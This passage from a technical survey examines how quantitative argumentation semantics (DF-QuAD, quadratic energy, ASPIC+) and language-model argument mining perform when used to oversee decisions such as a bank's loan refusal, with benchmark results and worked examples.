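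Another principle, *open-mindedness*, matters a great deal for oversight. *Balancing Open-Mindedness and Conservativeness in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (Potyka and Booth) calls a semantics open-minded if enough arguments to the contrary can eventually overcome a prior belief. The Euler-based semantics, the third option in *ArgLLM-App*, isn't open-minded, because it never lets an argument's strength fall below the square of its base score. *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (Potyka, 2018) gives an example in which an argument has a base score of 0.9 and attackers of the same strength. Under the Euler-based semantics, its strength falls to 0.86 with one attacker and 0.81 with ten, and is still 0.81 with a hundred. Under quadratic energy, it falls to about 0.5 with one attacker and about 0.01 with ten. If the threshold for accepting a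 claim is 0.5, no number of attackers can bring a claim that starts above about 0.71 below it under the Euler-based semantics. If a bank used this semantics, objections to such a claim could never lead the bank to reject it.

### Counting the same point twice

In the repayment example, all three supporting arguments rest on the same fact, that the applicant pays her rent. If they count as one argument with a strength of 0.4, DF-QuAD gives the claim 0.3 and quadratic energy gives it about 0.43. Both scores are now too low to accept the claim. The formulas disagreed earlier only because they treated the repetition differently.

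Neither formula can distinguish a paraphrase from a new argument, because neither uses the arguments' content. Quadratic energy is more vulnerable because it counts each paraphrase in full. DF-QuAD adds less for each repetition, but it still adds something. The danger is greater when a language model writes the arguments, because it can easily restate a point in ten ways.

*Gradual Semantics Accounting for Similarity between Arguments*, by Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues, proposed semantics for arguments that overlap. *A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity*, by Amgoud and David, generalises the idea by adjusting the strengths of attackers for their similarity to each other before aggregating them. This corrects the calculation, but someone still has to supply the similarity scores. Two witnesses who give the same account may have reached it independently, or one may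 have copied the other, and the wording alone doesn't show which.

### Cycles that never settle

In a graph with cycles, there may be no argument to start from. The usual procedure sets every strength to its base score, then updates all the strengths at once, repeating the update until they stop changing, but sometimes they never stop. In the graph with the disputed letter, each of the six arguments has exactly one attacker and no supporters. If every base score is 1, the first DF-QuAD update changes all six strengths to 0. Every attacker then has strength 0, so the next update returns all six strengths to 1, and they keep alternating between 0 and 1 forever.

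Quadratic energy does settle on that graph, but Potyka's technical report includes a graph with two arguments on which neither formula settles. Each argument attacks itself and supports the other, and their base scores are 0.9 and 0.1. Under DF-QuAD, the first argument's strength goes from 0.9 to 0.18, then to about 0.96, then to about 0.06, and the swings grow until it jumps between values close to 0 and 1.

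One remedy is to reduce the effect of attackers and supporters. Potyka shows that the known convergence guarantees for cyclic graphs rely on this, and that it makes a semantics less open-minded. For example, if a semantics counts only the strongest attacker and the strongest supporter and uses the Euler-based influence function, the strengths always converge, but no argument's strength can move more than 0.25 from its base score.

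The better remedy is to let strengths change gradually instead of in jumps. If *U*(*s*) is the result of applying the update to the current strengths *s*, the continuous version follows the differential equation

d*s*/d*t* = *U*(*s*) − *s*

In the continuous version, each strength moves gradually towards the value that the update would give it and stops when the two are equal. The ordinary procedure approximates this crudely, with a time step of 1, which is large enough to overshoot. On Potyka's two-argument graph, DF-QuAD still oscillates with a step of 0.8, but with a step of 0.5 it settles at strengths of about 0.64 and 0.36. In the disputed-letter graph, all six arguments settle at 0.5. On graphs without cycles, the continuous version gives the same answers as the ordinary one.

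Nobody has proved that the continuous version always converges. By 2018 Potyka had found no counterexample, and Yin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the continuous version had solved every known case. An overseer can tolerate the lack of a proof, because a program can detect strengths that are still changing after a time limit and report them as unresolved.

Freedman and colleagues accept a claim only if its strength is above 0.5, whereas Han and colleagues, in their debate system, also accept one at exactly 0.5. The first rule would withdraw the refusal in the disputed-letter case and the second would uphold it, although the grounded extension leaves it undecided.

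### Where base scores come from

The formulas give exact results from inputs that are usually imprecise. In the repayment example, DF-QuAD accepts the claim if the three supporters score 0.42 instead of 0.40, but few people would trust an estimate of an argument's strength to within 0.02.

Some applications have data that can be used to set initial strengths. Potyka's tutorial suggests scoring an expert's argument by the expert's track record, with a few imaginary cases added so that short records don't produce extreme scores. An expert who has been right five times and wrong twice gets about 0.67 with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added, and about 0.56 with ten of each. On social media, the number of likes can serve as a base score, though this measures popularity. Most arguments have no such data. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026), a study of persuasion in online discussions,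 calls the choice of initial strengths critical but underexplored, because earlier work mostly used synthetic settings with hand-made graphs.

Asking people for initial weights can also produce errors. *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation* (2025) warns that people who see several arguments together may struggle to separate an argument's initial weight from its final acceptability. Someone who gives a lower weight to the claim that the letter is genuine because of the forgery allegation has already counted the attack, and the formula then counts it again. A language model asked for initial weights might well make the same mistake.

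Freedman and colleagues obtain an argument's strength by prompting the language model for a percentage that rates how compelling a case the argument makes for or against its target. They instruct the model to consider both whether the argument is correct and how well it bears on the target, so one number covers truth and relevance. They also encourage moderate percentages when the model is unsure.

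*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl et al., 2025) tests whether more elaborate methods do better than this direct prompting. The three alternatives are semantic entropy, eccentricity and LUQ. Each draws ten samples from the model and measures how far they agree in meaning, on the assumption that a model that keeps changing its answer is unsure. The researchers tested the methods with three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o-mini) on three sets of true-or-false claims, covering common misconceptions, multi-step general knowledge and medicine. The graphs had one or two layers of arguments, and the main claim started either at 0.5 or at the model's own estimate. This gave 36 configurations, and the researchers evaluated each on 500 claims using DF-QuAD.

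| Method | Configurations tested | Best accuracy (ties included) | Best Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 36 | 25 | 18 |
| LUQ | 36 | 10 | 9 |
| Semantic entropy | 24 | 1 | 7 |
| Eccentricity | 36 | 1 | 2 |

Direct prompting was never significantly less accurate than the best method. Its largest lead over the runner-up was 14.6 percentage points, and its largest deficit was 2.8. It also uses much less compute, since it needs neither the extra samples nor a second model to compare them.

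The comparison was somewhat biased in its favour. The other methods produce raw scores on arbitrary scales, so Zhou and colleagues sorted these scores into 20 equal-sized groups and spread the groups evenly between 0 and 1. Even if a model was confident about nearly all its arguments, many of them would have received low scores. They acknowledge that this step probably put the other methods at a disadvantage. They also ran each configuration only once and used models that were small even at the time.

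Unlike accuracy, the *Brier score* takes into account how far each final strength is from the truth. It is the average squared difference between the two, with truth counted as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower is better. Someone who answered 0.5 to every question would score 0.25. Direct prompting did worse than that in 11 of the 36 configurations, including all four with Gemma 2 on medical claims, where its scores ranged from 0.297 to 0.353. With GPT-4o-mini it always did better, scoring between 0.135 and 0.225. Zhou and colleagues take their results as support for the view that stated confidence can be well calibrated, but the Brier scores support this only for the strongest of the three models. Direct prompting was the best method available even where it scored worse than a constant answer of 0.5.

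The main claim's own base score also had a large effect. With GPT-4o-mini on common misconceptions and one layer of arguments, eccentricity reached only 51 per cent accuracy when the claim started at 0.5, but 72 per cent when it started at the model's own estimate. The argument scores contributed almost nothing, and most of the improvement came from the model's prior opinion of the claim. A user who saw the graph might reasonably think the arguments had produced the verdict.

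Later work has done more to improve how systems use scores than to test whether the scores are calibrated. Han and colleagues, whose debate system also uses DF-QuAD, score an argument's validity and relevance separately, as a base score and an edge weight. Merging the two scores lowered accuracy from 78.4 to 76.7 per cent, and starting the main claim at 0.5 instead of at a model's estimate lowered it to 74.8. These results show that the inputs affect accuracy, but not whether 0.8 is the right score for a given argument.

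### What a strength of 0.6 means

In general, a final strength of 0.6 does not mean that the claim has a 60 per cent chance of being true, even if every base score is a well-calibrated probability. In the disputed-letter graph with base scores of 1, quadratic energy gives all six arguments a strength of about 0.68, including the claim that the letter is forged and the claim that it is genuine. Exactly one of these two claims is true, so their probabilities must add up to 1, but their strengths add up to about 1.36. A threshold of 0.5 would accept both claims, although no conflict-free set can contain them together.

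Potyka's tutorial also points out that influence in a QBAF runs only along the arrows, whereas probabilities normally influence each other in both directions. If an investigator learned that the bank was right that nothing documents the leave, the letter would probably be forged or irrelevant, so its probability should fall. But in the graph, raising the base score of *c* doesn't change the strength of *d*, because the arrow runs from *d* to *c*.

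Alfano and colleagues describe probabilistic argumentation frameworks, which give each argument a probability of being present. The probability that an argument is accepted is the sum of the probabilities of all the possible graphs in which it is accepted. This number has a clear meaning, but twenty uncertain arguments already produce about a million possible graphs. QBAFs avoid enumerating these graphs, but the strengths they compute can't be interpreted as probabilities.

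Strengths can still be compared if they come from the same formula and the same source of base scores. For example, an objection that lowers a claim from 0.6 to 0.4 has weakened it more than one that lowers it to 0.55. But a strength doesn't show why a claim has that value. Because of the balance principle, a claim that nobody has discussed and a claim with ten strong arguments on each side can both have a strength of 0.5, and an overseer should treat them very differently.

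A bank could also give strengths a meaning by comparing them with past outcomes. If about 60 per cent of past claims with strengths near 0.6 had turned out to be true, it could treat 0.6 as a rough probability for similar cases. It would have to repeat the check whenever it changed the formula, the model or the kind of claim. It could use the same records to choose the threshold, which Freedman and colleagues set at 0.5 without testing or tuning it. Without such records, it would be sensible to compute the verdict with more than one formula and with slightly different base scores, and to send the case to a person if the verdict changes, as it would for the repayment claim.

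## Turning natural-language reasoning into an argument graph

All of these calculations start from an existing argument graph, but reasoning is usually written as prose, whether by a loan officer or by an AI system explaining an answer.

*Argument mining* is the automatic extraction of arguments and their relations from text. Ajjour and colleagues' *ArgBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on argumentation tasks, describes the usual steps: splitting the text into units that have an argumentative function, classifying each unit (as a claim or a premise, for example), deciding which pairs of units are related, and labeling each relation, usually as support or attack. Building a graph also requires filling in what the writer left unsaid and, if the graph is quantitative, assigning scores.

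### One note, two graphs

Suppose a bank employee writes this note:

> The bank should refuse this loan, because the applicant did no work between March and September. She says she was on parental leave. Her file contains no record of leave. Her employer says she came back to the same post.

Even finding the arguments takes some judgment. The first sentence contains a claim and a premise, which one could treat as two units or as a single argument. *ArgBench* assumes that each unit is one sentence, to keep evaluation simple, and that works tolerably here. The second sentence is harder because nobody disputes that she *says* she was on leave. The useful argument is that she was on leave, with her word as the evidence.

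Next come the unstated premises. Logicians call an argument with a missing premise an *enthymeme*, and all four arguments in the note are enthymemes.

| Argument | Stated | Unstated |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Refuse the loan, because she did no work for six months. | Six months without work breaks her employment, and the bank refuses such applicants. |
| *b* | She was on parental leave. | Parental leave does not break employment. |
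| *c* | Her file has no record of leave. | If she had taken leave, the file would show it. |
| *d* | She came back to the same post. | Either "employers hold posts open for people on leave" or "someone who comes back has been away". |

The relations depend on those premises. Clearly *b* attacks *a*, and *c* attacks *b*. If the missing premise of *d* is that employers hold posts open for people on leave, then *d* is evidence of leave and attacks *c*. This gives what we will call the leave graph. A stricter reader would notice that the employer mentioned a return but not leave. Then *d* only confirms that she had been away, so it supports *a*. This gives what we will call the absence graph.

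To add scores, suppose a language model gives *a* a base score of 0.8, *b* 0.6, *c* 0.7 and *d* 0.6. The two graphs then lead to opposite results:

| | Leave graph | Absence graph |
|---|---|---|
| Role of *d* | attacks *c* | supports *a* |
| Grounded extension | {*b*, *d*} | {*a*, *c*, *d*} |
| Strength of *a* under DF-QuAD | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| The stated reason for refusing | fails | stands |

Both graphs are defensible readings of the same four sentences, and neither shows that another reading is possible. Even people who agree that *d* is evidence of leave could disagree about whether to draw it as an attack on *c* or as support for *b*. If they draw it as support, DF-QuAD still rejects the refusal, with a strength of 0.37. But the grounded extension ignores supports, so nothing would attack *c* and the refusal would stand.

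A single connecting word might have shown which graph was correct. "Her employer says, however, that she came back" suggests the leave graph, and "her employer confirms that she came back" suggests the absence graph. Vasileiou and colleagues describe work in which language models insert such missing connectives to make implicit relations explicit. This makes the text easier to process, but here the model would decide the case by choosing which word to insert.

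Whoever supplies an argument's missing premises helps make the argument. A charitable reader adds the premise that makes it strongest, which is good in a discussion but risky in oversight. If an AI system gave a poor reason for an action and a charitable extractor repaired it, the reviewer would be assessing a better reason than the system gave. An uncharitable extractor can make a sound argument look easy to defeat. A tool could at least display added premises differently from quoted ones, so people can challenge them separately.

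### What structured argumentation adds

In Dung's framework an argument has no internal parts, so a person has to judge which arguments attack which. *Structured argumentation* builds each argument from premises and rules, then finds the attacks mechanically. A survey chapter, *Logic-Based Approaches to Formal Argumentation*, compares three families of such systems: those based on deductive logic, assumption-based argumentation, and the ASPIC systems.

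ASPIC+ is the most useful of them for seeing what went on in the note. Its building blocks, as *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Preferential Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+* lists them, are a knowledge base, preferences and two kinds of rules. *Strict* rules capture deductively valid inferences. *Defeasible* rules capture presumptions, which may have exceptions. Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026), in *ArgGYM*, distinguish three ways to attack an argument:

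- *Undermining* attacks an ordinary premise, such as the statement that the file has no record of leave.
- *Rebutting* attacks a conclusion that someone reached by a defeasible rule.
- *Undercutting* attacks the step from premises to conclusion, without denying either.

The note needs six defeasible rules, in which ⇒ means "presumably":

- *r1*: she did no work for six months ⇒ her employment was broken
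- *r2*: her employment was broken ⇒ refuse the loan
- *r3*: she says she was on leave ⇒ she was on leave
- *r4*: she was on leave ⇒ *r1* does not apply
- *r5*: her file has no record of leave ⇒ she was not on leave
- *r6*: she came back to the same post ⇒ she was on leave

Argument *a* chains *r1* and *r2*. Argument *b* chains *r3* and *r4*, and it undercuts *a* by attacking the inference from six months without work to broken employment, not the premise that she did no work in that time. Argument *c* uses *r5*, and *d* uses *r6* followed by *r4*.

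Written this way, the arrow from *c* to *b* turns out to be only half of the story. One argument concludes that she was on leave and the other that she wasn't, so each rebuts the other, and the same goes for *c* and *d*. Preferences decide which of these attacks succeed. Say the bank trusts its file over the applicant's own word, and so ranks *r5* above *r3*. There are then three possible outcomes:

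| Ranking of *r5* (the file) and *r6* (the return to the same post) | Stated reason for refusing |
|---|---|
| *r6* above *r5* | fails |
| *r5* above *r6* | stands |
| no ranking | undecided |

The leave graph implicitly assumed the top row. Omitting *r6* gives the absence graph. The disagreement between two readers can now be traced to one rule and one ranking, and a third person can ask each reader to defend their position.

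Using preferences also requires choosing how to compare whole arguments. Deveci and colleagues use two principles. Under *last-link*, only the last defeasible rules in the arguments are compared, while under *weakest-link*, the premises and earlier defeasible steps can count too. If the employer's statement came from a forwarded email of doubtful origin, that could count against *d* under weakest-link, but only the rule would matter under last-link.

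*Assumption-based argumentation* is sparser. It has rules and assumptions, and each assumption has a *contrary*. An argument uses rules to derive a claim from assumptions, and the only way to attack it is to derive the contrary of one of its assumptions. So *r5* would become "if the file has no record of leave, and the file is complete, then she was not on leave", with "the file is complete" as an assumption. To attack *c*, an objector has to show that the file is incomplete. This makes people write down the presumptions their arguments rest on, which they leave out of ordinary prose.

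### Conclusions that cannot all be true

Strict rules can lead a program to accept contradictory conclusions. Suppose an employer's letter suggests that the applicant was on leave in June, while a benefits record suggests that she was unemployed that month. Both inferences are defeasible. Two strict rules also apply: anyone on leave has an employer, and anyone unemployed has none. A program that looks for explicit contradictions finds no conflict between "on leave" and "unemployed", because they are not formal negations of each other. ASPIC+ also doesn't allow the conclusion of a strict rule to be rebutted, so the program finds no attacks and accepts both that she had an employer and that she had none.

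Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, showed that existing systems could give results like this, and proposed *rationality postulates* that a sound system should satisfy:

- *Closure*: if the accepted conclusions include the premises of a strict rule, they include its conclusion too.
- *Direct consistency*: no two accepted conclusions contradict each other.
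- *Indirect consistency*: no contradiction appears even after one applies every strict rule to the accepted conclusions.

The standard fix is to add the contrapositive of each strict rule, such as "anyone without an employer is not on leave". The benefits record then yields an argument that she was not on leave, the letter yields an argument that she was not unemployed, and the conflict appears as a pair of rebuttals. The engine that Deveci and colleagues use does not add contrapositives automatically. In tasks where a model must modify a set of rules, they count the result as a failure if a claim and its negation are both accepted.

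There is no such guarantee when a language model draws arrows straight from text. An extension is conflict-free only with respect to the arrows in the graph, so it may contain two statements that can't both be true. Systems that give the model a smaller role can do better on this point. One is LLM-ASPIC+, which Fang, Li and colleagues presented in 2025. As Deveci and colleagues describe it, a language model handles the grounding and the reasoning, and an ASPIC+ component resolves the conflicts. But translating text into ASPIC+ is more demanding. The note needed four arguments and three arrows as a plain graph, but six rules and two rankings in ASPIC+, any of which can be wrong.

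### How well models translate

*ArgGYM* includes the most direct test of this translation on 2026 models. In one of its twelve tasks, a model reads a description in controlled English and writes a set of ASPIC+ premises, rules and preferences. A program then runs the answer, which counts as correct if every statement gets the same status as in the original theory, even if the rules differ. Another task gives the model a finished theory and asks it to work out the status of several claims itself. Each task has 120 problems.

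| Model and reasoning setting | Correct translation (%) | All claim statuses correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 99.2 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | 97.5 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 67.5 | 34.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, thinking on | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, extra high | 34.2 | 44.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, high | 14.2 | 15.8 |

Deveci and colleagues' results for the two Gemini models support leaving the verdict to a solver, because the models translated almost perfectly but made far more mistakes when they had to work out the consequences themselves. Both models also struggled to explain why a claim failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash fully diagnosed the failure, naming each point of attack and its kind, in only 57.5 per cent of cases, although its average partial score was 93.6. The study did not test Anthropic's models or OpenAI's proprietary ones.

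However, the 99 per cent is an upper limit for ordinary text. The descriptions come from sentence templates that state every premise, exception and preference, and they contain nothing like the employer's ambiguous remark. The prompt also gives the statuses that some of the claims should end up with. The result does show that formal notation is no longer the obstacle for the best models, which leaves the difficulty of deciding what people meant.

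In real text, the first difficulty is finding where each argument begins and ends. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) evaluates a system that builds complete graphs, counting a unit as correct only if it matches the human annotation exactly. Small boundary errors therefore lower the scores on every later step. Scores improve substantially when this problem is removed, which suggests that detecting spans, rather than classifying units or relations, is the main bottleneck. Exact matching probably exaggerates the problem for oversight, because an extra "therefore" at the start of a unit rarely changes a verdict, although merging two arguments into one can.

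A common scheme labels every pair of arguments as attack, support or neither, though some medical data also includes partial attack. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) applies the three-label scheme to debates in the European Parliament, where a speech can attack or support only earlier ones. Three coders with expertise in EU politics labelled 481 pairs as a test. Large reasoning models given no examples did better on this new material than smaller models with specialised training. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) reports that fine-tuned large models do best on the standard datasets, but that it is hard to trace why such a model assigned a particular relation. An overseer will mostly meet new material and will want to know why a relation was assigned, so the standard rankings are not much help in choosing a model.

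*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on a simpler task, judging whether a passage is for or against a given thesis. It reached 91.9 per cent accuracy on Args.me, a collection from debate websites in which every passage takes a side. On the UKP collection, which covers eight controversial topics and has a third option for sentences that make no argument, it reached 78.0 per cent. Always choosing that third option would score about 56 per cent. Asking the models the same question in several wordings and taking a vote typically raised accuracy by 2 to 8 percentage points, so their answers depended partly on phrasing. The models had trouble detecting implicit criticism, interpreting complex structures and matching arguments to specific claims.

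Some of the labels counted as errors may be defensible. The human annotators of UKP agreed with one another at a Cohen's kappa of 0.723, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That passes the usual threshold for reliable data, but careful people still differ on many sentences. A benchmark records one label for each sentence and discards the alternatives.

### An older baseline

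*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test on whole debates. It now serves mainly as a baseline because its four main models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B) date from 2024. The test used 19 debates from the website DebatePedia and the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*, in which people had already marked 303 relations among 325 arguments. The models received only a numbered list of the arguments in their original order. They had to rank the arguments by strength and, in some conditions, also reconstruct the graph.

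For comparison, the researchers ranked the arguments with QuAD, a predecessor of DF-QuAD, giving every argument a starting score of 0.5. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the model's ranking and the formula's were identical, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The F1 score for reconstruction combines the share of predicted relations that were correct with the share of real relations that the model found. A predicted relation counted as correct only if its two arguments and its label all matched.

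| Instructions | Rank correlation, DebatePedia | Rank correlation, *Twelve Angry Men* | Graph F1, DebatePedia | Graph F1, *Twelve Angry Men* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.11 | 0.11 | not measured | not measured |
| Step by step, no example | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Step by step, one example | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Step by step, three examples | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

The worked examples came from DebatePedia, which may be why going from one example to three helped much more there than on the play. The model also did worse on longer texts. With one example, the F1 score was 0.71 on the play's last act, which has 11 arguments, and 0.56 on its first act, which has 39. When Sanayei and colleagues rearranged the debates without changing any relations, Llama 3 70B's correlation with three examples fell from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play and from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia.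 The model had been relying partly on the order of speaking, which someone trying to influence an automated judge could exploit.

The low correlations are weaker evidence against the models than they appear. When all arguments start with equal weights, QuAD scores each one only by its attackers and supporters, not its quality, so any argument with neither scores exactly 0.5. A model that rated an argument lower because it was weak would therefore lose marks. The F1 scores are better evidence about extraction, and even the best, 0.71, means that many arrows in the graph are missing or spurious. These models also had the easier version of the task, because someone had already separated the arguments.

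### A complete mining system

Alfano and Greco, whose strength formulas came up earlier, also worked with colleagues on a system that goes from raw text to final strengths, described in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026). A specially trained model, which had scored an F1 of 0.92 in earlier tests, first tags the arguments in the text. A general-purpose model then extracts the rest, including the names of speakers and parties and the relations among arguments.

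The system decides how a later argument relates to an earlier one from the probabilities the model gives to the words "attack", "support" and "unrelated". It draws an arrow if the probability of attack, or of support, exceeds the other two combined by more than a threshold, and the excess becomes the arrow's weight. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, an arrow whose label has probability *p* gets the weight 2*p* − 1, so a probability of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.8 and 0.6 gives 0.2. The threshold was 0 in the tests, so an attack or support probability above one half always produced an arrow.

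Base scores start from a direct request for a number between 0 and 1. Alfano and colleagues found that the answers bunched together, mostly at 0.8 or 0.9. They therefore adjust each one by how predictable the argument's wording was, given the preceding text:

τ = τ_prompted × (1 + *m* − average *m*), cut off at 0 and 1

Here *m* is the average log-probability of the argument's words, rescaled so that the least predictable argument in the debate gets 0 and the most predictable gets 1. In a debate about a carbon tax, the claim that revenues can go into renewable energy rose from 0.8 to 1.0. An appeal to economic reality for the people of Birmingham fell from 0.9 to 0.4.

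The scores spread out, but predictability is a strange measure of merit. If the average *m* is 0.5, the least expected argument in a debate always loses half its score, even when the arguments barely differ. A familiar talking point would gain, yet the objections an overseer most needs are often unexpected. Plain prompting produces flat scores but doesn't penalise unexpected arguments.

They tested the system on ten debates they wrote themselves, averaging 324 words and about ten arguments, mostly using Qwen2.5 7B, a small model. They had no human labels for the relations, so they looked for implausible ones, such as speakers attacking their own arguments. These self-attacks made up 7.2 per cent of the attacks, compared with 17.8 per cent when the model gave its answer directly. Supports between opponents fell from 14.9 to 1.1 per cent. This is an improvement, but some of these relations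 may be correct, since people do concede points and correct themselves. The system also gives the model the speaker of each argument, so the model could do well on this check just by assuming that opponents always disagree.

The number of arrows is a bigger concern. The system found a relation in about 80 per cent of all pairs, or roughly 36 arrows for ten arguments. In the DebatePedia graphs that Sanayei and colleagues used, people marked about 12 relations for every 13 arguments, or 15 per cent of the pairs. Many of the extra arrows are probably indirect relations. In the loan note, for example, *c* helps *a* by attacking *b*, and a model asked about *c* and *a* on their own might well answer "support". The formula would then count the missing record twice, once through *b* and once directly.

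### How errors add up

If a model gets each of a graph's ten relations right with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. This is optimistic, because the model must also decide which arguments are unrelated. Ten arguments form 45 pairs, and at the same accuracy per pair the chance of a perfect graph is below 1 per cent. At 99 per cent accuracy it is about 64 per cent. Mistakes in earlier steps reduce these chances further. Vasileiou and colleagues cite a study in which language models did well on individual argumentation tasks but worse when the tasks were chained together.

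In practice, errors cluster, so some problems come out entirely right and others go badly wrong. In 45 of the 47 comparisons in *ArgGYM*, models got every part of an answer right more often than they would have if their errors were independent. If the same holds for extraction, perfect graphs are more common than the multiplication suggests. But the bad graphs would be worse than the overall accuracy figure implies, and that figure wouldn't identify them.

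Many errors also have no effect on the verdict. In the leave graph, removing the arrow from *d* to *c* or the one from *b* to *a* restores the refusal, but removing the one from *c* to *b* does not change the verdict on *a*. A program can check every doubtful relation this way by deleting it or reversing its label and computing the verdict again. A person then needs to review only the relations whose change alters the verdict. *From Argument Components to Graphs* proposes another safeguard, in which several AI agents debate how to label a relation, with a confidence-based gate. Neither safeguard would necessarily catch the ambiguity in the note, since a model can be confident in one of two defensible readings. Building the graph several times, with different models and wordings, has a better chance of producing both readings.

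### Whether people reason as the rules do

Even a perfect graph is of limited use if its semantics yields different conclusions from those people would draw. Cramer and Guillaume tested this in two experiments. In *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (2018), participants judged small sets of arguments on three themes, with a group discussion as part of the procedure. Preferred semantics and a rule called CF2 both predicted their judgments better than grounded semantics did. CF2 treats odd cycles much like even ones. If three witnesses each accuse the next of lying, no witness is accepted under grounded or preferred semantics, whereas CF2 gives three extensions, each accepting one witness.

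Their follow-up, *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks* (2019), used twelve graphs of three to eight arguments. Participants saw the arguments in ordinary language, set in a fictional scenario, together with a picture of the attacks. This time grounded semantics and CF2 best predicted their judgments. Some participants seemed to follow a simple strategy that matches the grounded extension, and others a more demanding one that mostly matches CF2. Designers therefore have no single human semantics to copy, although the cautious grounded semantics does match how many people reason unprompted.

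The main evidence on graded strengths comes from *Graphical representation enhances human compliance with principles for graded argumentation semantics* (Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, 2022), which found that people complied better with these principles when they could see the argument graph. Sanayei and colleagues cite this work in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* as a reason to treat QuAD as a proxy for human judgment. That goes beyond what the finding supports, because the models in their study had only a dialogue. The result is still encouraging for oversight. If seeing the graph brings a judge's conclusions closer to the formal ones, it may also help people follow a verdict and see where they disagree with it.

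Agreement with people is also an imperfect standard, because a semantics that matched human judgment exactly would reproduce familiar human reasoning mistakes. The experiments are more useful for showing which verdicts will need explaining, and these clearly include verdicts on odd cycles.

### What a graph leaves out

Even error-free extraction loses some information. Alfano and colleagues note that a plain quantitative graph omits an argument's author, date, topic and sentiment, and whether the speaker was being sarcastic or ironic. The graph also loses emphasis, because an objection that a speaker spends ten minutes on and one that gets half a sentence each become a single node.

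Their remedy is to store this information alongside the graph in a knowledge base that people can query. For example, someone can ask for the left-wing arguments about climate that right-wing speakers attacked, and get each one with its strength. Vasileiou and colleagues propose that every node should point to the passage it came from, so that the graph serves as an index to the text and a reader can check each node against the source.

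Both proposals help a person who goes back to check, but they don't change the calculation. Suppose the applicant writes, "Of course, this bank's files are always complete." An extractor that reads this literally adds a support for *c*, which strengthens the refusal. An "irony" label beside the node would leave that arrow in place unless another rule reversed it. Pietroń and colleagues also found that models have difficulty with implicit criticism, and a model that misses the irony when it draws the arrow will probably miss it when it fills in the label. Alfano and colleagues tested their scores and relations, but not whether the system recognises sarcasm.

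Shifts of meaning are harder still, because each sentence can be clear on its own. Suppose the bank's rules exclude applicants with a "career break", meaning a period without an employment contract, and the applicant writes that she "took a break from work when the baby came". An extractor that treats the two phrases as the same statement will record that she admitted to a disqualifying career break. Structured argumentation can keep the meanings apart by giving each its own symbol and adding a rule for when one implies the other. An objector can then challenge that rule, but whoever translates the text must first notice that there are two meanings. If nobody notices, the graph shows a premise that both sides appear to accept.

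## Does formal evaluation make a language model's verdicts more accurate?

Researchers have tested argument graphs on thousands of questions with known answers. Most of the gains and losses in accuracy are a few percentage points, and they depend a good deal on what the researchers compared the graph with. Using a graph could easily make a language model less accurate than answering directly, because the graph leaves out some of the text's content and building it adds mistakes. It could also make the model more accurate, because the model has to produce arguments on both sides and the graph determines how much each one counts.

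Han and colleagues found that existing systems share a four-stage workflow: build a graph, score or rank its arguments, evaluate it under a semantics, and decide. The designs differ most at the last stage. In some, the claim's final strength determines the verdict. In others, a program only gives a language model a list of the evidence the semantics accepted, and the model's verdict need not follow it.

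### ArgLLM

ArgLLM is the system by Freedman and colleagues that produced the Kepler example, and several later systems build on it. It prompts a language model for a single short argument supporting a claim and, in a separate prompt, for one attacking it. The model may decline if it finds no convincing argument. At depth 1, the graph contains only the claim and up to two arguments. At depth 2, the system also requests a supporter and an attacker for each of those arguments, for up to seven nodes in total. The claim starts at either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own estimate, and scoring, DF-QuAD and the 0.5 threshold then produce the verdict as described earlier.

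With a neutral start and depth 1, the formula does little more than compare two scores, since the claim ends above 0.5 exactly when the supporter scored higher than the attacker. With an estimated start, the verdict depends heavily on the model's initial score for the claim. If the claim starts at 0.9, the attacker has to outscore the supporter by about 0.44 to reverse the verdict.

In 2025, Freedman and colleagues published tests of seven models on 500 claims from each of three collections, which cover common misconceptions (TruthfulClaim), multi-step general knowledge (StrategyClaim) and medical exam questions (MedClaim). They also tested a larger model, GPT-4o, on the medical claims. These models are now well behind current ones.

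| GPT-4o on MedClaim | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 85 |
| Chain of thought (reasoning step by step first) | 85 |
| Stated confidence in the claim | 82 |
| ArgLLM, neutral start, depth 1 / depth 2 | 74 / 76 |
| ArgLLM, estimated start, depth 1 / depth 2 | 83 / 80 |

The best ArgLLM variant got ten fewer claims right than a direct answer, a gap that chance could explain. The best variant beat the best of the three simpler methods in six of the 22 combinations of model and collection. Four of those six involved Mistral or Mixtral, the two models Freedman and colleagues used to choose their prompts. They describe ArgLLM's accuracy as comparable to chain of thought's, which is fair for the versions with an estimated start. The neutral start lowered accuracy by about 6 points on average at depth 1 and 4 at depth 2.

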